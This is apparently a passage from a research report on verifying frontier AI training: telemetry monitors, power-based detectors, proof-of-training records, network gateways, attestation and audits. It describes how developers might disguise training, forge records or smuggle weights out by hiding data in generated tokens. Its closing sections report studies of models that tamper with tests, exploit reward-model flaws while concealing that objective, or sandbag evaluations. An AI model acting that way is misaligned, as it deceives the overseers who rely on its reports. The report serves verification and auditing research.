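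Kimpson's own method doesn't need examples of hidden training. The developer declares what the chip will run, the verifier records the current while the chip runs only that, and a monitor then raises an alarm whenever the signal departs from the recordings. Scher and Thiergart had proposed this kind of check, and Kimpson found no earlier test of it with sensors outside the chip. His monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained hidden training. On a separate test day it caught all 188 hidden episodes, half of them within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of that time, and half an hour of serving is too short to rule out a rate as high as six false alarms an hour.

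The method depends on the quality of the recordings. If they leave out a kind of work the developer has declared, the monitor raises alarms almost continuously while that work runs, and the verifier soon notices. Undeclared training in the recordings is harder to notice, because it can make the monitor stop detecting training without any sign that it has failed. Kimpson therefore wants verifiers to witness the recordings and to test the monitor occasionally with training they know about.

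An alarm from this monitor, unlike one from a classifier, indicates only that the chip is doing something undeclared, which may or may not be training. When Kimpson ran undeclared non-AI jobs, the monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time. He compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which obliges inspectors to investigate but doesn't establish a violation.

### How often an alarm would be right

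Suppose a verifier uses Rahman and Tajdari's classifier, with its 98.9% detection rate and 3.06% false-alarm rate, on a facility where 1% of the windows are training. Out of 10,000 windows, 100 are training, and the classifier flags 99 of them. It also flags 303 of the other 9,900. Only 99 of the 402 alarms, or about 25%, are correct.

| Share of windows that are training | Correct alarms per 10,000 windows | False alarms per 10,000 windows | Share of alarms that are correct |
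|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 306 | 3% |
| 1% | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 10% | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| 50% | 4,945 | 153 | 97% |

In Rahman and Tajdari's collection of runs, about 62% of which are training, 97.4% of the alarms were correct. That percentage would be lower in a data centre that rarely trains models. The verifier could reduce false alarms by raising the alarm threshold, but it would then miss more training.

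A verifier learns more by observing many different jobs than by observing one job many times, because errors within one run are correlated. If they were independent, two false alarms in a row would occur only 0.09% of the time, and at a facility with 1% training, an alarm on two successive windows would be right about 91% of the time. But neighbouring windows in Rahman and Tajdari's data share half of their readings, and a job that resembles training now will probably still resemble it an hour later. In an extreme case, the hardened classifier got every one of Kimpson's prompt-reading windows wrong. With a new window every 15 seconds, an hour of such a job would produce 240 false alarms that provide little more evidence than one.

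The absence of an alarm is also evidence against training, but its strength depends on whether the developer disguises the training. At the facility with 1% training, a window without an alarm has about a 0.01% chance of being undisguised training. If the developer has a disguise that the classifier detects only 43% of the time, the chance is about 0.6%, still more than half of the 1% the verifier assumed at the start.

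Given these numbers, telemetry is most useful where training would be unexpected. In a frontier developer's research cluster, a large share of the work is training, so most alarms would be correct but reveal nothing new. An alarm would be important in a data centre that the developer says it uses only to serve customers, but false alarms are likely to outnumber correct ones there. The verifier would need an easy way to check each alarm, such as asking for the job's records.

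### Who controls the readings

All of this assumes that the readings are genuine. A cloud provider can be fairly confident of this when it monitors a tenant, because the provider controls the machine and the tenant controls only its own programs. A regulator cannot be as confident when it monitors a company with its own data centres, because the readings pass through software that the company runs. The company could alter them or send old readings from an innocent job.

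Rahman and Tajdari list three safeguards that their results would need against such an operator. The monitor has to read the counters through a path that the operator can't tamper with. The hardware has to sign the readings with a secret key and tie each one to a fresh request, so that nobody can forge them or replay old ones. And the chip has to attest that the monitoring software is the approved version. Somebody would still have to build and defend these features. In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) say that the protections in today's chips are not strong enough, and point out that researchers have already broken Nvidia's confidential-computing mode at low cost. Nvidia doesn't intend that mode to withstand advanced physical attacks, but the owner of a data centre has full physical access to the chips.

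Monfared and colleagues propose a method for a verifier that trusts neither the chip nor the computer that controls it. The verifier sends the chip puzzles and times the replies, because a chip that is busy with other work replies late. Some puzzles load the arithmetic units. Another tests the memory. The verifier fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data, then asks at an unpredictable moment for a calculation that needs it. If the operator has moved the data elsewhere to make room for a model, the reply takes at least 350 milliseconds longer.

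In tests by Monfared and colleagues, larger language models running on the same chip caused longer delays, and a model with 72 billion weights left so little memory that part of the random data no longer fit. This is decent evidence that a verifier can detect heavy use of a chip it doesn't trust. But the method doesn't distinguish training from inference, and the researchers didn't work out how often it would be wrong. Running the puzzles continuously also uses power and slows down legitimate work, and the memory test takes up space that a customer's model could have used.

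The more direct solution is for the verifier to use its own sensor. To fool it, an operator has to change what the chip physically does, which takes more effort than changing a number in a file. An extra sensor can also detect activity that the chip's counters miss. Rahman and Tajdari connected one desktop computer to a metered plug and found that, for ordinary jobs, the readings from the plug and the chip's power counter rose and fell almost together. Several of the disguised jobs, however, shifted extra work to the computer's main processor, which added more than 100 watts at the plug but did not show up in the chip's counters.

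The drawback is the access required. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that their probe would need tamper protection and probably inspectors on site around the clock. Developers could also reasonably worry about exposing secrets, since researchers have used similar physical signals to recover a model's design and even some of its weights. A slower probe might be an acceptable compromise, because accuracy fell by only two percentage points when Gargiulo and Kulp kept one sample in 256.

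### From a few chips to a large cluster

The largest machine in these experiments had eight chips, and Gargiulo and Kulp and Kimpson each used only one. A frontier training run may use 100,000, spread over many servers and connected by a network that none of the tests included. If every chip in such a cluster had its own monitor and each raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, as Kimpson's did, the verifier would receive about 11,000 false alarms an hour. It would have to pool results across chips and look for alarms that occur together.

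Scale also helps the verifier because the chips in a large run work in sync. They compute, stop to exchange results, and start again, so the building's power draw rises and falls about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that tracks this cycle even as its speed changes. The detector needs only one power meter for the facility, taking at least two readings a second. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most effective of eight disguises evaded it in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a whole day it still detected at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small-scale tests, training under this disguise needed 93% to 267% more compute to reach the same loss.

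These figures come from simulated power data. If they held in practice, a cheap meter would be a serious obstacle to secret training, but Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real facility. They took their model of training from research on grid stability and devised their own model of inference. The detector also responds to any load with a similar periodic pattern, whether or not the load is training.

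To reveal anything about a workload, a power meter has to take frequent readings close to the building. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) estimates that a site with 10,000 H100s draws a steady 10 megawatts, and argues that an electricity company couldn't distinguish it by size from other industrial customers. Traffic between the chips during training would reveal even more, but it stays on the internal network. Useful telemetry from a large cluster therefore depends on the operator's consent or on an agreement that obliges the operator to give the verifier access.

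A verifier with a power meter could also estimate the most computation an operator could have hidden, without trying to classify it. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute* (2026) derives this upper limit from the measured power. Kimpson reports that the limit becomes much tighter if the verifier can rerun the declared jobs.

### Reinforcement learning blurs the categories

None of the training runs in these experiments used reinforcement learning, although it is now a major part of how developers improve their models. Each reinforcement learning step consists of generating attempts, scoring them, and updating the weights. Scoring takes very little time, according to *Fast LLM Post-training via Decoupled and Fastest-of-N Speculation* (2025). Only the update looks like ordinary training. Generation is physically the same as inference, and *SortedRL* (2026) notes that memory speed limits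 it just as it does when a model serves customers.

Generation usually takes up most of each reinforcement learning step. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier measurements of roughly 70%, 85% and over 90%, and found 49% and 58% in its own tests. *EfficientRollout* (2026) measured an average of 64% for a model with 7 billion weights. The share depends on how long the attempts are. In *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), which describes a Cantonese language model built in two sizes, generation took 37% and 23% of the time in a short first stage of reinforcement learning. It took 81% and 87% in the second stage, where the models reasoned at length.

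These are shares of time, and the shares of arithmetic are quite different. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per weight, and training on it takes about 6. If the developer trains once on every token that the model generates, and scoring takes little compute, generation accounts for only about a quarter of the FLOP. Generation takes so long because the model produces one token after another, and because a few long attempts hold up the rest. In one *EfficientRollout* test, 99% of the attempts were finished after 30 seconds, but the last one took 88. A verifier would therefore describe the same run very differently depending on whether it counted FLOP or hours.

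Telemetry classifiers label windows of time, and Kimpson, following Gargiulo and Kulp, counts a window as training if it contains at least one complete optimizer update. In the second stage for the smaller Cantonese model, a typical step lasted 462 seconds, of which 373 were spent on generation. A flawless classifier with five-second windows would label about four-fifths of this run as inference, and those labels would be correct under that definition. To recognise the run as training, the verifier would have to follow the same chips for at least one full step, nearly eight minutes in this case.

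Even this fails if generation and updates happen on different chips. The developer can then have a building full of chips that never perform an update but spend all their time on training the next model. The power signal doesn't show whether an output goes to a scoring program or to a customer. The developer could even save customers' conversations and decide later to train on them. So a rule that limits training but not inference would need to define whether this work counts as training, and the verifier would need to know where the outputs go.

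### What the label "training" leaves out

Rahman and Tajdari present it as an advantage that their method reveals nothing about a developer's data, weights or code. This benefits cloud customers, but it also means that the method cannot show what a run is for. A batch of protein sequences and a batch of legal contracts with the same number of tokens require nearly the same multiplications. In some runs of Kimpson's experiment, the software even did all the work of training but discarded every update, so the model never changed, and his monitor flagged these runs just as it flagged the real ones.

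Telemetry can add information about when a run happens and, with less certainty, how large it is. The 100,000-chip cluster from the earlier examples would pass 10^25 FLOP in a little under three days. A monitor that recognised training within minutes would leave the regulator most of that time to ask what the run was, provided the monitor could tell a single large run from many small ones. The regulator could estimate the compute used so far from the number of chips and how long they had run, but it could not learn when the developer planned to stop.

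Anthropic continued its other research while it delayed its next pre-training run, so a monitor in its data centres would probably have flagged training throughout December, whether or not the company was keeping its promise to delay. To check that promise, a verifier would have needed the company's own records to identify which model each job was training.

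## Checking a developer's record of a training run

Developers keep records of their training runs, including the data, code, settings and copies of the weights saved along the way. A developer could falsify these records, so researchers have designed several ways to check them without trusting the developer or exposing most of its secrets.

### The original scheme

Much of this work builds on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), which proposes a scheme for enforcing limits on large training runs. The scheme assumes that a developer would break a limit only if it could still appear to comply.

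The scheme starts with a chip's firmware (its built-in low-level software), which pauses the chip at random moments and copies the model weights in its memory to the developer's own storage. The timing is random because a developer that knew it could load innocuous weights just beforehand. In a large run, each chip holds only a slice of the model, so each snapshot contains only that slice. The firmware also computes a hash of the snapshot, a short string that works as a fingerprint. Changing a single weight changes the hash, and nobody can work out the weights from the hash. The chip keeps the hash for inspectors.

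The developer keeps a training record for every run. When an inspector finds a hash, the developer must hand over the matching slice of weights and the record of the run that produced them. A slice contains millions of numbers or more, so an unrelated run would almost never produce the same ones.

The verifier then recomputes only parts of the run, because repeating all of it would take as much compute as the original. It picks pairs of checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) that are *k* training steps apart. For each pair, it loads the earlier checkpoint, trains on the data that the record lists for those *k* steps, and compares its result *W′* with the later checkpoint *W*. The segment passes if ‖*W* − *W′*‖ < ε, meaning that the difference between the two sets of weights is below a small tolerance ε. The tolerance is needed because chips don't always round numbers the same way.

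Finally, governments track each chip from the factory to its owner and record it in a directory. Inspectors pick chips at random from the directory, confirm their serial numbers, read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering.

Suppose a rule limits training runs to about 10^25 FLOP and a developer owns 100,000 H100s. Shavit calculates how many chips inspectors must examine for a 90% chance of catching a run that goes on to double the limit. Only snapshots saved after the run passes the limit count as evidence, because the developer could have stopped before then. Doing the second 10^25 FLOP within 30 days takes at least 3,800 chips, or 3.8% of the total. A chip that saves a snapshot every ten days on average has a 95% chance of saving at least one in those 30 days, so a randomly chosen chip has about a 3.6% chance of holding an incriminating snapshot. Inspectors would need to examine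 around 62 chips a month, or roughly 770 a year.

Ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, would require about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can handle 1,000 a year, that would take 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

### How many checks are enough

The same arithmetic applies to the contents of a training record. If a share *f* of the items is false and the verifier checks *n* items at random, the chance that all of them are true is (1 − *f*)^*n*, so the chance of finding at least one false item is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. With 1% of items false and 300 checks, the chance of finding one is about 95%.

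| Share of items that are false | 100 checks | 300 checks | 1,000 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |

Because the formula doesn't include the size of the record, three hundred checks work as well on a billion items as on a hundred thousand. Recomputation could therefore take little compute even for a very large developer.

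These percentages hold only if the developer commits to its record, for example by handing over hashes, before it learns which items the verifier will choose. They also assume that a check exposes every false item. If it exposes only half of them, *f* is in effect 0.5%, and 300 checks catch at least one false item 78% of the time. If one in a thousand honest items also fails because of a hardware fault, 300 checks on a completely honest record will produce at least one failure 26% of the time.

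A false share of 1% can also be a lot of training. The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples could perform about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in a year, and 1% of that exceeds 10^25. False data is even harder to catch. In a run of a million steps on 17 trillion tokens, a developer could fit 170 million tokens about nerve agents into ten steps and declare something harmless in their place. A verifier who checked 300 random steps would have about a 0.3% chance of checking one of those ten. If the developer spread the tokens over the whole run instead, the record of every step would be slightly false, and the verifier would catch it only if the difference exceeded the tolerance.

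### Forged records

Forged records are a large problem that Shavit left unsolved. A developer that has broken a rule can use the true record to construct a false one that ends at the same weights, and it may be willing to spend more on the forgery than on the original run. For instance, it could report one long run as many short ones, each starting where the last ended. It could not do this if every run had to start from random weights that a known generator produced from a short number called a seed.

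A more general defence is to make the developer commit to its data and settings when training starts. The developer doesn't yet know what weights the run will produce, so it can't tailor a false record to match them. Shavit doesn't see an obvious way to extend this to reinforcement learning, because much of the training data doesn't exist when the run starts.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) developed the idea further in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. One of their tools lets a developer prove that it fixed its random seed in advance. Another uses the fact that a model temporarily fits its recent training data unusually well. If a record lists a batch of data just before a checkpoint, the checkpoint should have a lower loss on that batch than on similar data it hasn't seen. In their experiments, these checks caught every attack known from earlier research on proofs of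 training. The checks might miss new attacks, though the verifier can keep some of its tests secret while the developer commits to a record.

Later systems apply recomputation to commercial training, where a customer wants to check that a provider did the work it charged for. In *OVIG* (2026), the provider commits to the whole course of training, a committee reruns randomly chosen intervals, and the provider receives payment only if all of them pass. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) breaks fine-tuning and inference into blocks that a customer can recompute separately inside secure hardware. *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes a working platform that runs training jobs and signs a record of each one, but the platform handles only fairly simple models for tables and images.

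*SciCheck* (2026) checks whether a series of snapshots looks like one that a genuine run would produce. It takes this approach because two honest runs from different random starting weights end in different places. This could be useful when the verifier can't repeat the original conditions. With a recorded seed and checkpoints, however, the verifier can restart from the developer's own weights, so random differences in starting weights are much less of a problem.

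### Recording what enters and leaves a cluster

Since 2023, some researchers have shifted their focus from chip firmware to network cables, partly because rival states are unlikely to trust the same chip. Cankaya (2026) notes in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* that researchers have built hidden flaws into chips by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, and that these flaws are nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. New chips also take years to design and install, while a verifier could add equipment to the cables of existing data centres.

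*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a "Secure Gateway Device" for every connection between a cluster and the outside world. The device computes hashes of all data passing in either direction and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the developer stores the data. Months later, the verifier can pick a hash and demand the data behind it, and the developer can't substitute other data without changing the hash. The device also overwrites unused fields in each packet and releases packets on a fixed schedule, because a developer could otherwise hide messages in those fields or in the packets' timing.

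This is meant to keep the developer from getting the results of a secret training run out of the cluster unrecorded. It doesn't directly prevent the run itself. Cankaya and colleagues identify one serious leak. When a model generates text, small rounding differences leave some freedom in its choice of words, and the developer could use that freedom to encode about 0.1 bits per token. A cluster of 200,000 chips, each producing 2,000 tokens a second, could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Making the model's output exactly reproducible would stop most of this leak.

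The researchers expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months, with parts costing less than labour. Nobody had built one when they published. Their software simulation handled 39 megabits a second, while a single typical connection at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits a second. Other devices have already performed the main functions separately, some at full network speed, so building one looks like more of an engineering problem than a scientific one.

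### Recomputing the work on isolated machines

A hash proves only that the data hasn't changed since the device recorded it. Somebody has to repeat the computation to find out whether the data is what the developer claims. Cankaya's design, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, adds this step.

Alongside the stored data, the developer keeps a list of what it claims its machines were doing at each moment. The verifier picks random entries, and the developer loads the corresponding data into an isolated room inside its own facility. The room contains at least three small clusters from separate supply chains, including one trusted by the developer, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, reruns the computation and tests the result against the agreed rules. The clusters release a verdict only if they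 agree. Missing data counts as a failed check. A result that doesn't match leads to an investigation, since the cause could be a false claim or a technical fault.

For an exact match, the clusters must add numbers in the same order as the original chips did. The developer therefore logs the chip type, the software versions, how the work is divided between chips, and the size of each batch. Cankaya reports reproducing the arithmetic of a language model with four billion weights this way, though for inference, not training.

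Cankaya's target is for the equipment to cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. The paper is a working draft with long lists of open questions, including how to install the taps securely and how to power them.

Training is also harder to check than inference, or serving a model to users. A group of a few hundred chips can serve a model to customers by itself, so taps can capture the relatively light traffic in and out of the group. To check a large training run, a verifier needs either a boundary around the whole cluster or taps on its internal links, which carry so much data that the verifier could probably record only random samples. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists unresolved problems with splitting the light signals on those links and recommends starting with a demonstration on inference alone. Verifiers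 may therefore be able to check how a developer serves its models well before they can check how it trains them.

The bandwidth limits that Scher and Thiergart suggested, which would permit inference but not large-scale training, are more developed. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* reports experiments in which such limits distinguished inference from training, and describes a prototype by the hardware firm Amodo Design. But these limits work by preventing training on a cluster, so they don't help a verifier find out what happened on a cluster where training is allowed.

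### Attestation by secure hardware

With attestation, the chip itself reports which program it is running. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) reviews how this works in trusted execution environments (TEEs), protected areas that shield a program and its data from the machine's operator. When the program starts, the chip computes a hash of it and signs the hash with a key tied to that chip. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a program it has already reviewed. If the reviewed program logs the data and compute it uses, the verifier has good reason to believe the log.

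Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use attestation to process AI requests without seeing their users' data, so companies have a financial reason to improve it. Gloria Z expects attestation to reduce performance somewhat, and notes that researchers have tried verification methods of this kind on a small model but still need to test them on frontier models in real operation.

The signature is only as trustworthy as the manufacturer, because anyone who controls the manufacturer's master keys can sign false reports. A data-centre owner with physical access may also be able to extract a chip's key. Both risks may be acceptable for a company protecting its customers from a dishonest employee, but are much harder to accept between rival states. The hash may also omit settings that change what the program does. When the security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's system, it stressed such omissions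 as a source of vulnerabilities.

Some researchers propose a separate security processor next to each AI chip. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), such a processor could count FLOP, hash the training data, destroy its secrets if somebody opened it, and help prove that certain operations did not happen. Existing chips cannot gain these features through a software update, so the approach would cover only future hardware.

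### Accounting for the rest of the work

An attested log covers one program, but the same machine may be running others. Gloria Z gives the example of a data centre with 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, whose operator diverts 1% of the capacity to undeclared work. In about 100 days, the hidden work reaches 10^24 FLOP, the stricter limit in MIRI's draft treaty, and every attestation could still be genuine.

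Random checks on declared jobs can't find undeclared work. The verifier also needs compute accounting, which means adding up the compute used by the declared jobs and comparing the total with what the chips could have done. Over 90 days at 40% utilisation, the example cluster of 100,000 chips performs about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP. If the declared jobs add up to 2.8 × 10^26, the developer may have hidden 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the threshold Anthropic has proposed, or it may have hidden nothing and run the chips at 36% utilisation.

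Recomputation can help settle this, because a verifier that reruns a sample of the declared jobs can measure how fast they should have run. Cankaya also suggests using a memory test, like the one Monfared and colleagues ran on a single chip, to look for undeclared work on a whole group of servers. Filling the servers' working memory with random data would take tens of minutes, and filling their storage drives would take hours, so verifiers could do this occasionally but not continuously. In June 2026, Cankaya wrote that others were working on the accounting problem but had not yet published.

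### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for convincing somebody that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer could prove, for example, that certain hashed weights and data produced a hashed result, and keep all three secret. But generating a proof takes far more computation than the work it verifies. One of the fastest systems needs 803 seconds on a data-centre chip to prove a single forward pass of a model with 13 billion weights, which the chip can run in well under a second. Baker and colleagues cited an estimate that proving a training run would multiply the computation required by about 500,000.

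Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang think they can reduce the developer's extra cost to between 2% and 10%, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run (*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, 2026). In their design, the developer publishes a combined hash of its model design, dataset and starting weights before training. During the run, it publishes hashes of intermediate results while taps record the traffic between servers. Without this independent evidence, a developer could invent a consistent record for a run that never took place.

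The verifier then challenges random steps. The developer reruns each one on ordinary chips and proves that randomly chosen numbers in the result are correct. If at least 1% of the numbers in a result are wrong, the probability that 4,605 such choices miss all of them is about 10^−20. This probability applies only to a result the verifier challenges, so a false step that is never picked goes undetected, as in any other sampling scheme.

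Most of the overhead comes from forcing chips to do their arithmetic in a repeatable order, which slowed the training of a seven-billion-weight model on eight H100s by 1.6% to 8.2%. The overhead for a frontier model is an extrapolation, and some common ways of dividing a model between chips would currently increase it.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a proof of concept could be ready in about three years, compared with six to ten for purpose-built verification chips. They list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving the backward pass, which nobody has demonstrated for a model with even a million weights. (They presumably mean in the chips' own arithmetic, since they credit earlier systems with proving individual training steps in a simplified form.) If this fails, they would have to redesign the protocol. The design also leaves out reinforcement learning, training across several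 data centres, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Many leading developers rely on at least one of these, so the "possible" in the title refers to what further research might achieve.

### What developers and states fear to expose

A developer's weights are its product, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The developer's data, model design and training methods may be worth nearly as much to a competitor. Records of inference contain customers' conversations. States also worry that a rival could use its monitoring equipment to spy, possibly on military work.

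All of the designs give the verifier hashes or proofs instead of the data, but the data must still be readable somewhere. Shavit proposed a neutral cluster that both sides trust and that is disconnected from outside networks. The more recent designs don't depend on a single trusted machine. In the gateway device, an optical splitter gives the developer a copy of everything the verifier receives, so the developer can recompute the hashes and confirm that nothing else was sent. The developer also controls the transmission's timing, because the verifier's equipment could otherwise leak secrets through tiny delays.

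Cankaya's isolated room carries the greatest risk to the developer, since the verifier's computers handle the developer's weights and data there. A machine rigged to leak data could reveal one bit with each disagreement it caused, and even a few bits could matter, so the two sides would have to agree on how many faults to tolerate. The room may need only three racks of equipment, which makes it far easier to guard than a whole data centre. TEEs encrypt the data in memory, but timing and traffic patterns can still reveal some of it. Zero-knowledge proofs expose the least. In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the verifier could infer little more than the model's approximate size and number of layers.

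Human inspectors pose a different problem because they remember what they see. An article in Lawfare argues that software is safer because both sides can examine all the code and confirm that it sends only what they agreed to share. It cites a demonstration of mutually inspected code by the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic.

Confidentiality limits what the verifier learns, because a machine that outputs only "compliant" or "not compliant" can't reveal anything that nobody thought to test for. Keeping the records helps, because the verifier can run new tests on old data, and developers who cheat would have to anticipate tests that don't exist yet. But the two sides would still have to agree on each test, and a developer may well refuse one that examines its methods too closely.

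### What a verified record establishes

If these designs worked as intended, a verifier could answer with some confidence the third of the five questions, which asks what a developer has trained, and on what. The record would show when a run began, how much compute and which data it used, and how much of the training was reinforcement learning. The data and reward would also offer clues to the run's purpose, but auditors would have to interpret them. No one can do this for a frontier model today. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that no technical means existed to check developers' claims about their training runs. The field is also small. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes the first workshop of its kind on verifying AI treaties, which brought together about 40 people.

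Even a perfect record covers only the chips inside the system. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task, and the gateway design explicitly leaves it out. Shavit expected gaps even among known chips. Many of the hundreds of thousands sold before 2023 lacked the necessary security features, and some newer ones would need exemptions because they also do work such as climate modelling. Small training runs could go undetected, as could a short fine-tuning run on a copied model, even though it might add a dangerous skill.

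A developer also creates the record only as training happens. A pre-training run would be easy to recognise in a verified record because it starts from random weights. By early January 2027, a verifier could therefore have confirmed that Anthropic had not started one on the monitored chips in December, but the record could not have shown what the company would do next.

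## What audits can learn about the purpose of training

An auditor here is any outsider whom a developer lets examine its non-public records, whether voluntarily or because a law requires it. Auditors can read things that no power meter or hash captures, such as a team's reasons for wanting a new dataset or the budget for a run that won't start for six months. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for such work, from a time-limited check of one system to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. The paper covers safety and security claims rather than the purpose of training, but an auditor would need many of the same records to assess either.

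### Records and the aims they reveal

The data mixture is the list of sources in a training set and the weight each one gets. An auditor can learn most from it where it differs from what a developer would collect by default. Suppose descriptions of software attacks make up 0.01% of the text on the public web but 1% of a training set of 17 trillion tokens, or 170 billion tokens. That share is a hundred times the natural one, so somebody decided to raise it. The mixture doesn't show why, because even a developer that wants its model to refuse questions about nerve agents needs examples of such questions.

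Reward functions (the scoring rules in reinforcement learning) and training environments (the simulated settings in which a model attempts tasks) are more specific. But a reward is often a stand-in for what the developer wants. A developer that wants a model that programs well may reward it for passing automated tests, and the model may learn to tamper with the tests. An auditor who read only the reward function could predict the tampering but might wrongly conclude that the developer wanted it.

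Internal evaluations show which abilities a developer cares enough about to measure, but developers measure some abilities because they want them and others because they fear them. A developer could have either reason to test whether a model can help design a pathogen. An auditor can often tell which reason applied by finding out what happened after a high score. A developer that feared the result would have added safeguards, while one that wanted it might have given the project more chips.

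Compute budgets show how much chip time each project gets, and when. If a project's share of reinforcement learning compute rises from 2% to 20% in half a year, the company evidently wants more of whatever the project produces. A small budget is harder to interpret, because a short fine-tuning run can use little compute and still matter a lot to the company.

Of these records, only project documents (proposals, schedules, meeting notes and contracts) normally give reasons. But people write them for an audience, so an engineer who needs chips will stress whatever the leadership currently favours. If a run is still months away, the developer may not have chosen the final data or written the rewards, so the auditor may have little besides budgets and project documents.

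### A dual-use example

Suppose an auditor finds that a developer is using reinforcement learning to teach a model to find flaws in software. In each task, the model gets a program with a known flaw and earns a reward for locating the flaw and proving it is real by crashing the program. A company that sells security software to hospitals would want this training, because a tool that reports flaws without proving them gives engineers too many false reports, but so would a company that builds tools for breaking into hospitals.

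Evidence should change the auditor's opinion only if it is more likely under one explanation than under the other. Bayes' rule puts this as a multiplication:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the product is defensive ÷ probability if it is offensive)

If the auditor starts with even odds, and any project of either kind would include these tasks, the ratio is 1 and the odds stay even. Reading another thousand tasks of the same sort doesn't help. The auditor needs evidence on which the two products would differ:

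| Evidence | More likely with a defensive product | More likely with an offensive product |
|---|---|---|
| Other training tasks | Repairing flaws without breaking the program | Staying inside a system unnoticed |
| Software used for practice | Programs that customers maintain | Programs that a chosen target uses |
| Internal evaluations | Time taken to repair a flaw | Success against an active defence |
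| Handling of new flaws | Reporting them to the software's maker | Keeping them secret |
| Contracts | Customers testing their own systems | Customers interested in other people's systems |

Suppose the auditor judges that 80% of defensive projects would spend half of their training on repairs, but only 20% of offensive projects would. Finding that a project does so raises the odds that it is defensive from even to 4 to 1, or 80%. If a written policy of reporting new flaws is six times as likely in a defensive project as in an offensive one, also finding such a policy raises the odds to 24 to 1, or 96%.

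That second step assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent, which they aren't if one manager arranged both with the audit in mind. A developer can also write a policy in an afternoon, so the sixfold ratio is probably far too high. Repairs that take up half of the training budget are much more expensive to fake.

Some of the signs in the table are ambiguous even when the company is honest. Hospitals hire specialists to attack their networks and report the weaknesses, and those specialists also want a model that avoids setting off alarms. The developer may plan to sell to both markets, or may not have decided. A contract signed after the training run can give the model a new use without changing its weights.

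An auditor learns much more from finding a contract for attack tools than from finding no such contract. Harack and colleagues list this asymmetry in proving negative claims among the general difficulties of verification. Random sampling works well on a training record with 1% false entries, but it is nearly useless for finding a single document. If only one of 50,000 documents is incriminating, a random sample of 300 has a 0.6% chance of including it. The auditor has to follow leads instead, such as an unexplained item in a budget or a remark by an engineer.

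### Looking for hidden objectives in a trained model

Auditors can also study the trained model itself, which is useful if they suspect that the records are incomplete. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, describes a blind test of this approach that Anthropic ran in 2025. One group of researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective. The model was to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during reinforcement learning, to get high scores even when this made its answers worse for users. The researchers invented 52 flaws, such as giving recipes higher scores if they include chocolate, and trained the model on made-up documents describing them. They then trained it to exploit most of the flaws and to conceal its objective when asked. The model also exploited flaws that it had seen only in the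 documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

Four teams that didn't know the objective had three days to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could only converse with the model, and it failed. One failed team is weak evidence about what auditors can do without inside access. The successful teams also had training data with documents that described the flaws outright. They might not have that advantage in a real audit, because a developer with something to hide could withhold such documents.

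*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested the approach on a larger scale. An AI agent used various tools to investigate 56 models built with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as a secret loyalty to one country. Its success depended heavily on how the models had been trained. It did better on models trained on documents than on those trained on example conversations, and worse on models trained more thoroughly not to confess. Tools for examining a model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only converse with the model. This makes it more plausible that the three successful teams in the earlier experiment got their edge from the training data and not the weights.

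Auditors have also failed in tests of this kind. For *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some of which deliberately underperformed in evaluations, and a second team could not reliably identify those models.

Even an auditing method that always worked would only reveal what a model had learned in training, which may differ from what the developer wanted. In the Anthropic experiment, the two were the same by design. In ordinary development, a model could easily learn to exploit its reward model by accident, and auditors who found this objective in the weights could not tell whether anyone had intended it. A developer may also try to train a dangerous skill and fail, in which case an audit might find no sign of the attempt. These methods also require a trained model, so they cannot be applied to one that the developer only plans to train.

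### What evaluators saw inside Anthropic

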